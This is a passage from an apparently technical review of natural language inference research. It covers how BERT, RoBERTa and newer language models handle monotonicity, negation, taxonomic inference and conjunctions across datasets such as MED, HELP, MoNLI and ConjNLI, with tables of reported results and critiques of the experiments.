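| MNLI and multiple-quantifier set | 59.6 | −49.3 | 14.0 | 62.1 | −18.8 | 78.4 |
| MNLI and HELP | 67.0 | 29.8 | 47.9 | 72.1 | −4.1 | 84.4 |

The downward correlation went from −67.5 to 29.8 on 30 items. If the two labels are equally common and BERT makes both kinds of error equally often, the coefficient is twice the percentage accuracy minus 100, so BERT went from about 5 correct answers to 19 or 20. That change is far too large to be luck. But someone guessing would get 20 or more right about one time in twenty, so the final score is only weak evidence that BERT had learned to do these inferences. We can be more confident that it had stopped getting them systematically wrong.

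Disjunction barely moved. On 38 items, a change of two points is less than the effect of one answer.

The multiple-quantifier set, which adds 500,000 pairs, helped much less than HELP. Geiger, Cases and colleagues generated its sentences from a formal grammar, translated them into first-order logic and labelled the pairs with a theorem prover (*Stress-Testing Neural Models of Natural Language Inference with Multiply-Quantified Sentences*, 2018). Adding the set raised BERT's downward correlation by 18 points, compared with 97 for HELP, and lowered its accuracy on MNLI by 6.2 percentage points. Yanaka and colleagues think HELP did better because it includes word replacements and controls more carefully which inference each pair illustrates. But the two sets also differ in other ways. The artificial sentences made up more than half of the combined training data, which alone could explain the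 loss on MNLI.

### Gains in one direction, losses in the other

If BERT had learned from HELP how operators determine polarity, it should have improved in both directions and on nested operators. MED's tags show a less even pattern:

| Type of item | Number of items | MNLI only (%) | With HELP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double reversal (all upward) | 240 | 74.2 | 28.7 |
| "And", upward | 175 | 94.3 | 88.0 |
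| "And", downward | 106 | 24.5 | 40.6 |
| "Or", upward | 96 | 4.2 | 32.3 |
| "Or", downward | 138 | 80.4 | 40.6 |
| Conditional, upward | 29 | 51.7 | 62.1 |
| Conditional, downward | 120 | 15.8 | 20.0 |
| "Any", "ever" and similar, upward | 64 | 20.3 | 35.9 |
| "Any", "ever" and similar, downward | 266 | 44.0 | 60.2 |

Accuracy fell most on double reversals. "Every cook who is not a tall man ran" entails "Every cook who is not a man ran", because "every" and "not" each reverse the direction and the two reversals cancel. Before training on HELP, BERT could get such items right by ignoring both operators. Its accuracy afterwards was 28.7%, which suggests that it had started to treat any sentence with a downward operator as downward, without counting the reversals. HELP's labels account for double reversals, so wrong labels probably didn't cause the drop.

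Accuracy on the "or" items rose in upward positions, where adding "or" gives a valid inference, and fell in downward positions, where it doesn't, as one would expect if BERT had become more willing to accept a longer hypothesis. Accuracy on conditionals improved very little. After training on HELP, BERT still got four out of five downward conditionals wrong, even though HELP covers "if".

Yanaka and colleagues also trained BERT on sets of 50 to 5,000 HELP examples, with each set containing only upward or only downward examples. Adding upward examples improved its performance on upward items and worsened it on downward ones, while adding downward examples had the opposite effect. This is hardly surprising, since a model trained on only one direction can fit its training data without using the operators.

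In a more informative test, Yanaka and colleagues trained BERT on 5,000 examples and varied the share from each direction. Once more than half were downward, BERT did better on downward items than on upward ones, and its upward accuracy kept falling as the downward share grew. These mixtures contained both directions, so the operators were useful for predicting the labels, but BERT's accuracy still depended heavily on which direction was more common. When HELP is added to the whole of MNLI, upward accuracy falls much less. They suggest that MNLI's size limits this side effect.

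### The "few" and "a few" test

Yanaka and colleagues found 394 MED items that every model got wrong, and 148 of these were downward inferences with "few". One has the premise "Few of the books had typical or marginal readers" and the hypothesis "Few of the books had some typical readers". The inference is valid, but it would fail if "a few" replaced "few" in both sentences, because the books in question might have had only marginal readers. Deleting "few" also reverses the direction of valid inference.

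The researchers made both changes and gave the new items to BERT. It gave the same answers as before, which had been wrong but were now right. On these items, BERT evidently didn't use the difference between "few" and "a few". However, the researchers chose the items from those that every model had got wrong, so the sample is biased and we can't tell from this test how often BERT would miss the difference in other sentences.

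### Lack of data or limits of the model?

These results leave open the question behind HELP, whether the failures came from a lack of data or from the models' design. The large gain from HELP points to a lack of data, but the losses on upward items and double reversals point to the models' design.

The HELP paper also examines 68 items in FraCaS and the GLUE diagnostics that all the models got wrong. Of these, 44 were neutral pairs whose hypothesis used only words from the premise, such as "He is either in London or in Paris" and "He is in London". Another 13 were valid inferences to a longer sentence, such as from "I don't want to have to keep entertaining people" to "I don't want to have to keep entertaining people who don't value my time". Yanaka and colleagues point out that HELP has about 21,000 pairs of these kinds, so the difficulty may not come from a lack of data. This argument is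 reasonable for modifiers such as "who don't value my time", but weaker for "or", because HELP has only 438 disjunction pairs.

*Probing Natural Language Inference Models through Semantic Fragments* (Richardson, Hu and colleagues, 2019), published soon afterwards, supports the data explanation. Its generated test sets cover eight topics in logic and meaning, including monotonicity with 14 types of quantifier. BERT did badly at first, but after a few minutes of extra fine-tuning it mastered the monotonicity sets and kept its scores on SNLI and MNLI. However, the monotonicity sentences for both training and testing came from the same simple grammar, with a vocabulary of 119 words, so a model could do well by learning how these particular sentences work.

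In *Do Neural Models Learn Systematicity of Monotonicity Inference in Natural Language?*, Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues (2020) tested the two explanations more directly. They generated sentences with four upward quantifiers ("some", "a few", "at least three", "more than three") and four downward ones ("no", "few", "at most three", "less than three"). The two directions were equally common, as were the two labels, and a theorem prover confirmed every label. The researchers then controlled which combinations of quantifier and edit the models saw in training.

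BERT could learn both directions when the data was balanced. In the hardest version, the training data paired one quantifier with every kind of edit and every quantifier with one kind of edit. BERT got about 75% of the unseen combinations right, while two other networks stayed near chance. When the training data also paired one upward and one downward quantifier with every edit, BERT reached 100%, so it had learned the direction of the remaining quantifiers and could apply it to edits not paired with them in training.

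It could not apply them reliably to new sentence structures. Accuracy fell when the test sentences began with a single extra adverb, as in "Slowly, several small dogs ran", though the adverb makes no difference to the inference. Nested clauses caused more trouble. BERT trained on sentences with at most one embedded clause scored as follows:

| Sentences in the test | BERT (%) | Tree-structured network (%) |
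|---|---|---|
| No embedded clause | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| One embedded clause | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| Two embedded clauses | 75.2 | 86.4 |
| Three embedded clauses | 55.0 | 58.6 |
| Four embedded clauses | 49.9 | 48.4 |

Models trained only on sentences with two embedded clauses also scored about 50%, which is chance, on sentences with none, such as "Some dogs ran". Those sentences would be easier for a model that worked out polarity one operator at a time. BERT seems to have learned which quantifiers are upward and which are downward, but not a general procedure for combining them. Training on more examples of any given sentence structure would fix the errors on that structure, but English has an unlimited number of structures.

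### Do tree-structured networks do better?

Polarity depends on grammatical structure, so one remedy is to build that structure into the model. A tree-structured network does this by combining words into phrases and phrases into sentences according to a grammatical analysis. In the 2020 experiment, such a network did better than BERT on sentences with two embedded clauses when both had trained on sentences with at most one. But when the training data included sentences with two, BERT did better on sentences with three, scoring 77.9% to the tree-structured network's 68.0%.

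Chen (2021), in *Attentive Tree-structured Network for Monotonicity Reasoning*, reported the best result on MED up to then, 75.7% overall, with 81.4% on upward items and 74.5% on downward ones. The network was trained on HELP and a fifth of MNLI. BERT scored 71.6% after training on HELP and all of MNLI, so the two models differ in training data as well as design, and the smaller share of MNLI may have given Chen's network a better balance between the two directions. When trained on HELP alone, Chen's network scored 66.0% overall and only 55.7% on upward items.

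Chen also replaced the tree with an ordinary sequential network to see how much the tree contributed. Reported accuracy fell from 75.7% to 58.6%, but the lower figure is unreliable. All four scores for the version without a tree are identical to those Chen gives elsewhere for the full network trained only on MNLI, and the scores by direction don't average to the stated total.

Another test suggests that Chen's network also learned something specific to its training sentences. Before training on the monotonicity sets from Richardson and colleagues, it scored 46.0% on the simpler set and 63.0% on the harder one. Training on both sets raised the scores above 96%.

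The HELP paper's results don't support its claim that ESIM improved more than the other models, which it had offered as another argument for trees. On the GLUE diagnostics, BERT's overall correlation rose by 33.4 points and ESIM's by 25.9. ESIM gained the most only on SICK, another NLI test set, where it had started from the lowest score.

Tree-structured models were also no longer necessary for sentences with several quantifiers. According to *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), only tree-structured models designed for the task had scored above 50% on the hardest version of a 2019 multiple-quantifier test. A fine-tuned BERT model then did well on it. Pretraining apparently gave BERT something that other general-purpose models lacked, though the test sentences still came from fixed templates.

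### Evidence from "any" and "ever"

Negative polarity items such as "any" and "ever" normally need a downward position, so researchers can use them to study direction without asking a model to judge inferences. A model that predicts them well may have learned to recognise such positions. Jumelet, Denić and colleagues (2021), in *Language Models Use Monotonicity to Assess NPI Licensing*, tested this on small language models trained on Wikipedia text. They took each model's internal state just before "any" or "ever" would appear and trained a simple classifier to predict from it whether the position was upward or downward. The classifier was right 97% of the time.

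The classifier might have been detecting only that "any" was likely to come next. To check, the researchers removed every sentence with a negative polarity item from the training text and trained new models on the rest. The classifier still got 95%. They also tested it on kinds of sentence it hadn't seen in training, and accuracy ranged from 97% for determiners such as "no" to 66% for superlatives, with 78% for quantifiers. The models had thus learned a partly general distinction between upward and downward positions from ordinary text, without labelled inferences.

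This makes it less likely that neural networks fail on downward inferences because they can't represent direction. They may represent direction but not use it to decide what follows. Jumelet and colleagues leave that question open, since the models could be tracking some other property that downward positions share.

Later work has also complicated the link with monotonicity. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) notes that questions allow "any" although they aren't downward positions, and that a 2023 study found that models handle such words less uniformly than the 2021 account implies. *Mandarin Wh-Indefinites Follow Nonveridicality in Multilingual LLMs, Unlike English any* (2026) reports, in its review of research on English, that no single localised mechanism covers the different constructions that allow these words.

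### Quantifier direction in large language models

Early results for large language models are hard to interpret. *Simple Linguistic Inferences of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty, 2023) tested several models on 100 entailed and 100 neutral items from MED, without giving them any worked examples. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 got 70% of the entailed items right, the best result, but no more than 56% of the neutral ones. The March version got 88% of the neutral items right but did worse than the June version on the entailed ones. The two versions evidently differed in how readily they answered "entailment". The paper divides the items by label, not by direction, so we can't tell from the scores whether either version favoured upward inferences.

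Larger models don't improve evenly across quantifiers either. *Probing Quantifier Comprehension in Large Language Models* (2023) found that as models grew, they got better at telling "few"-type quantifiers from "most"-type ones but worse at understanding the "most" type. One would expect the opposite if downward quantifiers were always harder.

By 2025 the best models could reason accurately with "all", "some" and "no" in short arguments. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms, arguments with two premises and a conclusion. Six models judged validity correctly more than 95% of the time, and five scored below 70%. Many syllogisms can be restated as monotonicity inferences. For example, if no mammals are fish and all whales are mammals, then no whales are fish. This is a downward inference because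 it replaces "mammals" with the narrower term "whales". The high scores suggest that the best models can follow quantifiers in both directions, at least when an argument has a short, standard form.

An upward preference can still appear when a model has to infer the quantifier from examples. Wang (2025), in *Uncovering Implicit Bias in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Concept Learning*, gave models 20 examples of the form "Alice has 5 of the 10 boxes", each labelled yes or no for whether Alice had "the desired quantity". The hidden rule was a proportion such as "more than half" or "less than half". In a second version, the question stated the rule. Guessing would score 50%.

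| Model | "More than half", from examples (%) | "Less than half", from examples (%) | "More than half", stated (%) | "Less than half", stated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-13B | 77.2 | 41.8 | 84.2 | 77.0 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 90.6 | 44.2 | 92.2 | 90.2 |
| K2-65B | 92.8 | 78.4 | 94.2 | 92.8 |

When the question stated the quantifier, the two larger models did almost equally well in both directions. Wang suggests that the gap in the first version arises because "less than half" contains a hidden negation, which makes it a more complex concept to learn. A simpler explanation may be that "the desired quantity" itself suggests having a lot of something. Replacing that phrase with a neutral made-up word would help separate the two explanations.

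Downward quantifiers don't seem especially hard for a network to learn when the data are balanced. *Cognitive Thermometers* (2026) describes a 2019 experiment by Shane Steinert-Threlkeld and Jakub Szymanik, who trained networks on the meanings of single quantifiers. The networks learned both "at least 4" and "at most 3" more easily than the non-monotone "at least 6 or at most 2". This fits the 2020 finding that BERT learned both directions from balanced examples.

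Recent models still sometimes repeat BERT's mistake in the "few" test, giving the same answer after a change that should alter it. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) took questions that models had answered correctly and negated them, so that they needed different answers. The models changed their answers in only 28.9% to 62.6% of cases. The negation test requires models to produce an answer, whereas MED asks for a judgement about two given sentences, so a model could fail the negation test and still do well on downward inferences.

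## Can models use what they know about kinds of things under negation and quantifiers?

"A dog barked" entails "An animal barked", because dogs are animals. With "no", the inference is reversed. "No animal barked" entails "No dog barked", but "No dog barked" doesn't entail "No animal barked", because a fox might have. To make these taxonomic inferences, which depend on what kind of thing something is, a model has to know that dogs are animals and work out whether the sentence allows a step from the specific word to the general one or the reverse. A model that can do only the first could get every "a dog" item right and every "no animal" item wrong.

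MNLI gives little evidence about either ability because very few of its items are taxonomic. MED has many more items that depend on word relations.

### MED's lexical items

MED's lexical items depend on a relation between two words, while most of the others add or remove a phrase. Yanaka and colleagues scored BERT on both kinds, with and without HELP in the training data:

| Direction | Kind of item | Number of items | MNLI only (%) | With HELP (%) |
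|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upward | Lexical | 743 | 81.0 | 70.8 |
| Upward | Non-lexical | 1,077 | 84.1 | 79.6 |
| Downward | Lexical | 477 | 46.1 | 64.6 |
| Downward | Non-lexical | 2,793 | 18.8 | 71.2 |

Before training on HELP, BERT did much better on the downward items that required word knowledge than on those that didn't, so a lack of word knowledge can't have been its main problem. The gap probably arose because BERT tended to reject longer hypotheses. Replacing one word with another barely changes the length, so BERT's errors on those items were less one-sided.

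On lexical items, HELP seems to have changed which direction BERT favoured more than how often it was right. With both directions combined, lexical accuracy went from about 67% to 68%, while non-lexical accuracy went from 37% to 74%. HELP replaces words using WordNet, but if this had taught BERT new word relations, upward lexical accuracy should have risen too, and it fell by 10 points.

The slices can't show, though, whether a model got a lexical item wrong because it didn't know the word relation or because it applied the relation in the wrong direction. The lexical tag also covers synonyms, for which direction doesn't matter. To tell the two causes apart, we need similar word pairs in both upward and downward sentences, with nothing else changed.

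### MoNLI's positive and negated halves

Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) built such a dataset, Monotonicity NLI (MoNLI), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation*. They took sentences from SNLI's training set, picked a noun in each and looked up more general and more specific nouns in WordNet. They kept a replacement only if the new noun also occurred in SNLI's training data and the new sentence read naturally.

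For example, "The three children are not holding plants" became "The three children are not holding flowers". The first sentence entails the second, and the reverse pair is neutral. Each replacement yields two items, one for each label. Without "not", the labels would be reversed.

MoNLI has 2,678 items: 1,476 positive items, in which no downward operator applies to the replaced noun, and 1,202 negated items, in which "not" applies to it. The sentences in a pair differ by a single word, so sentence length and word overlap barely help a model predict the label. All the nouns appear in SNLI's training data.

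Geiger and colleagues tested a bag-of-words model (CBOW), a simple sequential network (BiLSTM), ESIM and BERT. All four had been trained on SNLI. The last two columns give their scores after further training on part of the negated half:

| Model | SNLI (%) | Positive half (%) | Negated half (%) | SNLI after training (%) | Negated half after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBOW | 78.9 | 64.6 | 22.9 | 65.9 | 95.5 |
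| BiLSTM | 81.6 | 73.2 | 37.9 | 74.6 | 93.5 |
| ESIM | 87.9 | 86.6 | 39.4 | 56.9 | 96.2 |
| BERT | 90.8 | 94.4 | 2.2 | 90.5 | 90.0 |

BERT's 94.4% on the positive half suggests that it had learned most of the word relations. Its 2.2% on the negated half means that it nearly always gave the answer that would have been right without "not". So it had learned the relations but couldn't apply them correctly under negation, a conclusion that MED's scores don't allow.

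BERT could hardly have learned the second ability from SNLI, where only 38 examples have a negation in both sentences. Adding MNLI, which has about 18,000 such examples, made almost no difference. That fits the finding that very few of MNLI's negated pairs are downward inferences.

A model could get the positive half of MoNLI right without checking that the two nouns are related. According to *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025), more general words tend to occur in the hypothesis of entailed pairs and in the premise of non-entailed ones, at least in the dataset for which it gives counts. A model could therefore learn to predict entailment whenever the hypothesis has the more general word. MoNLI wouldn't expose this shortcut, because one noun in each pair is always a kind of the other, so it has no unrelated pairs like "plants" and "dogs".

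### Training with held-out words

Geiger and colleagues split the negated half by noun between training and testing, so that a model couldn't succeed by memorising that "plants" and "flowers" make an entailment in negated sentences. The 1,002 training items involve nouns such as "person", "instrument" and "food", and the 200 test items involve "dog", "building", "ball", "car", "mammal" and "animal". No substituted word occurs in both sets, so a model has to apply the reversal to words it hasn't seen reversed.

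All four models scored at least 90% on the test items. They apparently got the word relations from pretraining. BERT scored only 62.3% without pretraining, and ESIM scored 35.5% without pretrained word vectors.

A model could score well in this experiment by reversing word relations everywhere, whether or not a sentence is negated, because every training and test item contains "not". ESIM may have done something like this, since its accuracy on SNLI fell by 31 points. BERT probably did not, because it kept its accuracy on SNLI, where many entailments go from a specific noun to a general one. The test is also narrow, since "dog" and "building" account for 152 of the 200 items.

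### Does BERT compute the word relation and then reverse it?

A short program can solve all of MoNLI by looking up the relation between the two nouns and reversing it if the sentences contain "not". Geiger and colleagues wanted to know whether the trained BERT model did the same internally.

They first trained simple classifiers, known as probes, to predict the word relation from BERT's internal vectors. These succeeded at almost all of the 36 places examined (three words or markers at each of 12 layers). But a vector can contain information that the model never uses, so the researchers turned to interchange interventions, in which they replace part of the model's internal state with the corresponding part from a different input. One of these works as follows:

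1. BERT processes a negated pair with "trees" in the premise and "elms" in the hypothesis, and answers "entailment". The relation goes from general to specific, which is a valid step under "not".
2. BERT processes another pair, with "pugs" in the premise and "dogs" in the hypothesis. Here the relation goes from specific to general. The researchers save the vector for "dogs" at the third layer.
3. BERT processes the first pair again, but the researchers put the saved vector in place of the third-layer vector for "elms". The later layers then run as usual.
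4. If that vector carries the word relation, the later layers now have a specific-to-general relation in a sentence that still contains "not". The answer should change to "neutral".

A swap between two pairs with the same relation should leave the answer unchanged.

Geiger and colleagues ran about seven million swaps at this location, one for every combination of two MoNLI items. They then searched for groups of items within which every swap had the effect that the program predicts, and found groups of 98, 63, 47 and 37 items, together about 9% of the dataset. If each swap had a random effect, the expected number of such groups with more than 20 items would be less than one in a hundred million.

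That comparison rules out chance, but not some other regularity, such as swaps working better between similar words. The largest group involves only 13 of the dataset's 69 more specific nouns. The search was not exhaustive, though, so BERT may follow the program on more items than these. The word "partially" in the paper's title seems fair.

In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) later swapped only some components of a vector, which they found by optimisation. In a BERT model trained on MoNLI, they found one set of components at the ninth layer for the word relation and another for negation. Swapping these gave the predicted answer every time.

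But the components for the word relation could be split almost perfectly into two parts, one for each noun. BERT seemed to be storing the two nouns separately, rather than a judgement that one is a kind of the other. It must still combine them somehow to answer correctly, but this result weakens the case that BERT first works out the relation and then reverses it. The method is also flexible enough to find apparent structure where there is none. On another task, it gained more control over the answers of untrained networks as the networks got larger.

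### Teaching models to recognise direction

If models know word relations but not directions, one remedy is to teach them direction as a separate task. Rozanova and colleagues took sentences from HELP, replaced the phrase that changes with "x", and trained models to classify the position of x as upward or downward. The position is downward in "There were no x today" and upward in "Some x are allergic to wheat".

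One of the models was RoBERTa, a successor to BERT with more pretraining, which had already been trained on MNLI. It learned the task well, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 97.6 out of 100 on sentences held out of training. The researchers then trained it on HELP's inference pairs and compared it with a version that had skipped the direction task:

| Training after MNLI | MoNLI, upward (%) | MoNLI, downward (%) | MED, upward (%) | MED, downward (%) | MNLI (%) |
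|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2 | 5.3 | 82.1 | 25.8 | 94.1 |
| HELP | 94.7 | 98.7 | 64.5 | 86.3 | 82.7 |
| Direction task, then HELP | 98.8 | 97.2 | 65.2 | 85.1 | 81.0 |

The direction task added little. Overall accuracy rose from 96.5% to 98.1% on MoNLI and fell from 77.4% to 76.4% on MED. The task helped most clearly on SNLI, where accuracy dropped by 11 points with it and 19 without it. HELP alone accounts for nearly all the improvement on downward items.

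After training on HELP, RoBERTa did well on both halves of MoNLI, so it must have used "not" to choose the direction, and the earlier worry about models that reverse everything doesn't apply here. It did less well on MED's wider range of operators, where its upward accuracy fell by about 17 points, so learning how "not" affects word relations is evidently not the same as learning how quantifiers affect them.

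RoBERTa lost more than 11 points on MNLI when Rozanova and colleagues trained it on HELP after MNLI, probably because it forgot some of what it had learned from MNLI. BERT lost only 0.2 points when Yanaka and colleagues mixed HELP into the MNLI data.

A companion study, *Decomposing Natural Logic Inferences for Neural NLI* (Rozanova, Ferreira and colleagues, 2021), looked for the two kinds of information inside the models. It put noun pairs, most of them from MoNLI, into sentences from MED and HELP, and labelled both the word relation and the direction. It also included unrelated nouns, which MoNLI lacks. Probes recovered the direction poorly from large models trained only on MNLI, and better once the models had also trained on HELP. Jumelet and colleagues could easily read direction from language models with no inference training, so training on MNLI may weaken information that it rarely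 requires. This is only a guess, because the two studies used different models and methods.

### Evidence from newer models

In *Not all Negation Cues are Equal*, Tan and Blanco (2026) tested small language models on the 200 test items from MoNLI's negated half, without training them on the task. Llama 3.2 scored 43.5% with one billion parameters and 48.5% with three billion, while the larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa, trained on SNLI, scored 6.0%. The Llama models lacked the strong upward bias but did no better than guessing. Extra training to predict whether the next sentence in a text contains a negation raised their scores to 51.0% and 50.0%, respectively. These results are weak evidence about the largest current models.

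Larger models are also evidently better at keeping to the right kind of answer than at applying negation when they answer questions. In the negation test from *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, GPT-5.6 Luna changed its answer in 48.0% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 60.3%. When they changed it, the new answer was of the right kind about 95% of the time, such as another city for "What is not the capital of Spain?"

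Two studies of models that process both images and text are relevant to the first ability. *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (2025) tests whether models answer consistently when a more general term replaces the object named in a question. It finds that the training mainly helps models use taxonomic knowledge, rather than gain more of it.

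*Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models* (2026) examines how models extend general category names to new images. Shuffling the training data within categories made almost no difference, but shuffling it across categories made the models much worse. The models seem to rely on members of a category looking alike rather than applying "every dog is an animal" as an abstract rule. Neither study tests downward inferences.

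MoNLI is also limited as a test of the second ability because its "not" always applies to the replaced noun, so a model only has to detect the word. *ScoNe* (She, Potts and colleagues, 2023) describes a test set with up to two negations per example, some of which don't affect the label. Fine-tuned RoBERTa models solved it. InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, failed with most prompts, even when asked to reason step by step. But it handled negation correctly when completing short stories, so its failures may have had more to do with the format than with negation.

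*Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (Yanaka and Yamamoto, 2026) also found that accuracy depended on the format of the answer. After ten examples, the small model Qwen3-4B correctly copied out the part of a sentence that a negation affects in 76.0% of cases, but correctly named the last word of that part in only 32.6%.

Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026), in *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, applied interventions like those used on BERT to two newer models, Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini, without further training. Given "John did not visit PlaceA" and the claim "John visited PlaceA", a model could first check whether both describe the same event and then whether both are affirmative or both negative. The researchers found separate components for these two steps. For pairs about different events, changing both sets of components in Qwen3-8B produced the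 intended "true" or "false" answer in at least 92% of cases, while changing either set alone did so in under 3%. The components they identified using "did not" also worked for "failed to".

But this procedure requires the two events to match exactly. "No one visited PlaceA" contradicts "John visited PlaceA", yet the procedure would return "unknown" because "no one" and "John" are different subjects. To get the right answer, a model also has to recognise that John is one of the people "no one" rules out. Doan and colleagues did not test that step, which taxonomic inference adds to plain negation.

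## What does ConjNLI show about how models handle "and", "or" and "but"?

In propositional logic, "A and B" is true when both parts are true, and "A or B" is true when at least one is. So "A and B" entails A, but "A or B" does not. "But" works like "and", with an added contrast. English often departs from these rules. If it didn't, a program could label inferences with conjunctions much as HELP's program labels inferences with quantifiers. Saha and colleagues built ConjNLI to include the departures. Mistakes with these words could matter a good deal, since 38.8% of the sentences in the Penn Treebank, a collection of grammatically analysed English, contain "and", "or" or "but".

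### Boolean and non-boolean uses

A conjunction is boolean if it behaves like the corresponding connective in logic. "He is a Worcester resident and a member of the Democratic Party" entails "He is a member of the Democratic Party", just as "A and B" entails B. ConjNLI also has several kinds of non-boolean conjunction:

- **Totals.** "In total, the flooding and landslides killed 3,185 people in China" doesn't entail that the flooding killed 3,185 people. The number belongs to both causes together, so ConjNLI's convention is to call the shorter sentence a contradiction.
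- **Names.** If Gilbert coached at Franklin and Marshall College, it doesn't follow that he coached at Franklin College. The label is neutral, because he could have coached at both.
- **"Or" that restates.** "Upon completion, it will rise 64 stories or 711 ft" entails "Upon completion, it will rise 711 ft", because the two measurements describe the same height.
- **"But" meaning "except".** "Fowler wrote or co-wrote all but one of the songs" contradicts "Fowler wrote or co-wrote all of the songs".

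Saha and colleagues also count "or" between two dates as non-boolean. If someone began recording "in 1889 or 1890", only one of the years can be right, whereas "or" in logic allows both. But "in 1890" is neutral on either reading, because we don't know whether it was that year. In the examples they used to train their annotators, they call the "or" in "In 870 or 871" a "boolean exclusive-or", so the distinction between boolean and non-boolean isn't entirely clear.

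Under negation, "or" follows propositional logic. "All devices they tested did not produce gravity or anti-gravity" entails "All devices they tested did not produce gravity", because "not (A or B)" is equivalent to "not A and not B". A model that had learned to answer "neutral" whenever half of an "or" phrase is removed would get this wrong. To answer correctly, a model also has to take account of "not", as in the downward items in MED.

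"He can play as a striker or a midfielder" is a harder case. Most people would conclude that he can play as a striker. Saha and colleagues describe this "or" as boolean, but in standard logic, "A or B is possible" doesn't imply that A is possible. Linguists call this inference free choice. It arises when "or" occurs under a word such as "can" or "may". *Experimental Pragmatics with Machines* (2024) describes it as conveying that each alternative is an open possibility.

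### From Wikipedia sentences to labelled pairs

Saha and colleagues chose Wikipedia because its sentences are often complex, and they looked for sentences with several conjunctions, negation or quantifiers. They then made pairs as follows:

1. A parser finds the two phrases on either side of a conjunction. In a longer list, it takes only the two phrases next to the conjunction.
2. A program removes one of the phrases. Swapping the premise and hypothesis of the resulting pair has the effect of adding a phrase.
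3. The program also makes pairs by replacing something in a phrase. It raises numbers by one, exchanges people's names for others picked at random from the dataset, and replaces other words with an antonym or a word for something of the same kind.
4. A person checks that both sentences are grammatical, since the parser sometimes misidentifies the joined phrases.
5. Two experts in NLI label the remaining pairs separately and then discuss their disagreements.

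The experts had first studied ten examples with explanations, and they agreed closely.

The program can't supply the labels because the effect of an edit often depends on the verb. If a show "premiered on 27 June 2016", it didn't premiere on 28 June, so changing the date produces a contradiction. Changing "East-West" to "North-South" in "He also played in the East-West Shrine Game" produces a neutral hypothesis, because someone can play in both games.

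The final dataset has the following labels:

| Part | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 204 | 281 | 138 | 623 |
| Test | 332 | 467 | 201 | 1,000 |

Always answering "neutral" would score 45.1% on the development set and 46.7% on the test set. In the test set, 537 items contain "and", 471 contain "or" or "nor", and 135 contain "but". These counts add up to more than the test set's 1,000 items because many sentences contain more than one conjunction.

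A RoBERTa model shown only the hypotheses scored 35.15% on ConjNLI. Saha and colleagues conclude that the dataset is free of the hypothesis cues found in SNLI and MNLI. However, ConjNLI has no expert-labelled training set, so the model presumably learned from another dataset, such as MNLI. If so, its low score means that MNLI's cues don't work on ConjNLI, but ConjNLI's hypotheses could still contain cues of their own.

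### What models scored in 2020

RoBERTa did best of the models that Saha and colleagues tested without special training for conjunctions. All the models in this table had been fine-tuned on SNLI or MNLI:

| Model | Training data | MNLI (%) | ConjNLI development (%) | ConjNLI test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority baseline | None | About 35 | 45.1 | 46.7 |
| BERT | SNLI | Not given | 60.0 | 59.4 |
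| BERT | MNLI | 84.1 | 58.1 | 61.4 |
| RoBERTa | SNLI | Not given | 61.0 | 63.5 |
| RoBERTa | MNLI | 87.6 | 64.7 | 65.5 |

The older ESIM network scored 53.1%. MNLI-trained RoBERTa scored 22 points lower on ConjNLI than on MNLI, but still 19 points higher than always answering "neutral".

On the test set, RoBERTa got 65.4% of the items with "and" right, 59.9% of those with "or" and 81.5% of those with "but". Saha and colleagues attribute the low score for "or" to its many meanings and the high score for "but" to its fewer non-boolean uses. Another reason could be that "but" often joins whole clauses. For example, "It is a white solid, but impure samples can appear yellowish" makes two claims, each of which follows from the whole sentence. If an edit removed either clause, a model that predicts entailment whenever the hypothesis is made up of words from the premise would be right.

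One of the annotators also sorted the development set into boolean items, where conjunctions behave as they do in logic textbooks, and non-boolean items, which made up about 34% of the set. RoBERTa scored 68% on the boolean items and 58% on the others. The non-boolean items were harder, but about three fifths of its errors were on boolean ones.

Some of these mistakes may have had little to do with conjunctions. For example, one premise uses "and" to join India's length and width, and the hypothesis changes the width from 2933 km to 2934 km. RoBERTa labelled the pair as entailment. To label it correctly, a model mainly has to notice the changed digit and treat the measurements as exact.

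RoBERTa's score on ConjNLI doesn't depend much on the random seed, which determines the starting values of the weights added for fine-tuning and the order of the training examples. Saha and colleagues trained it on MNLI with ten seeds, and its score on the development set averaged 64.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. Scores on HANS can vary far more between seeds, probably because many of its items follow the same few templates, so a model that gets one wrong tends to get similar ones wrong too. ConjNLI's sentences are more varied, so the seed's effects on different items largely cancel out.

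### Changing "and" to "either ... or"

Saha and colleagues tested whether RoBERTa's predictions depended on the conjunction at all by taking 100 random examples with "and", replacing it with "either ... or", and changing the correct label to match. For example, "He received bachelor's degree in 1967 and PhD in 1973" entails "He received bachelor's degree in 1967", but "He either received bachelor's degree in 1967 or PhD in 1973" neither entails nor contradicts it.

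RoBERTa had labelled most of the original pairs correctly. Its answers to all 100 pairs stayed the same after the change, so most were now wrong. Its success on the originals evidently didn't depend on "and". Saha and colleagues think it was relying on the word-overlap heuristic that HANS tests.

This is stronger evidence than the similar test with "few" and "a few" on MED, where Yanaka and colleagues had picked only items that every model got wrong. Here the researchers chose the examples at random, but they don't report exact accuracy before and after the change, and the test covers only one substitution.

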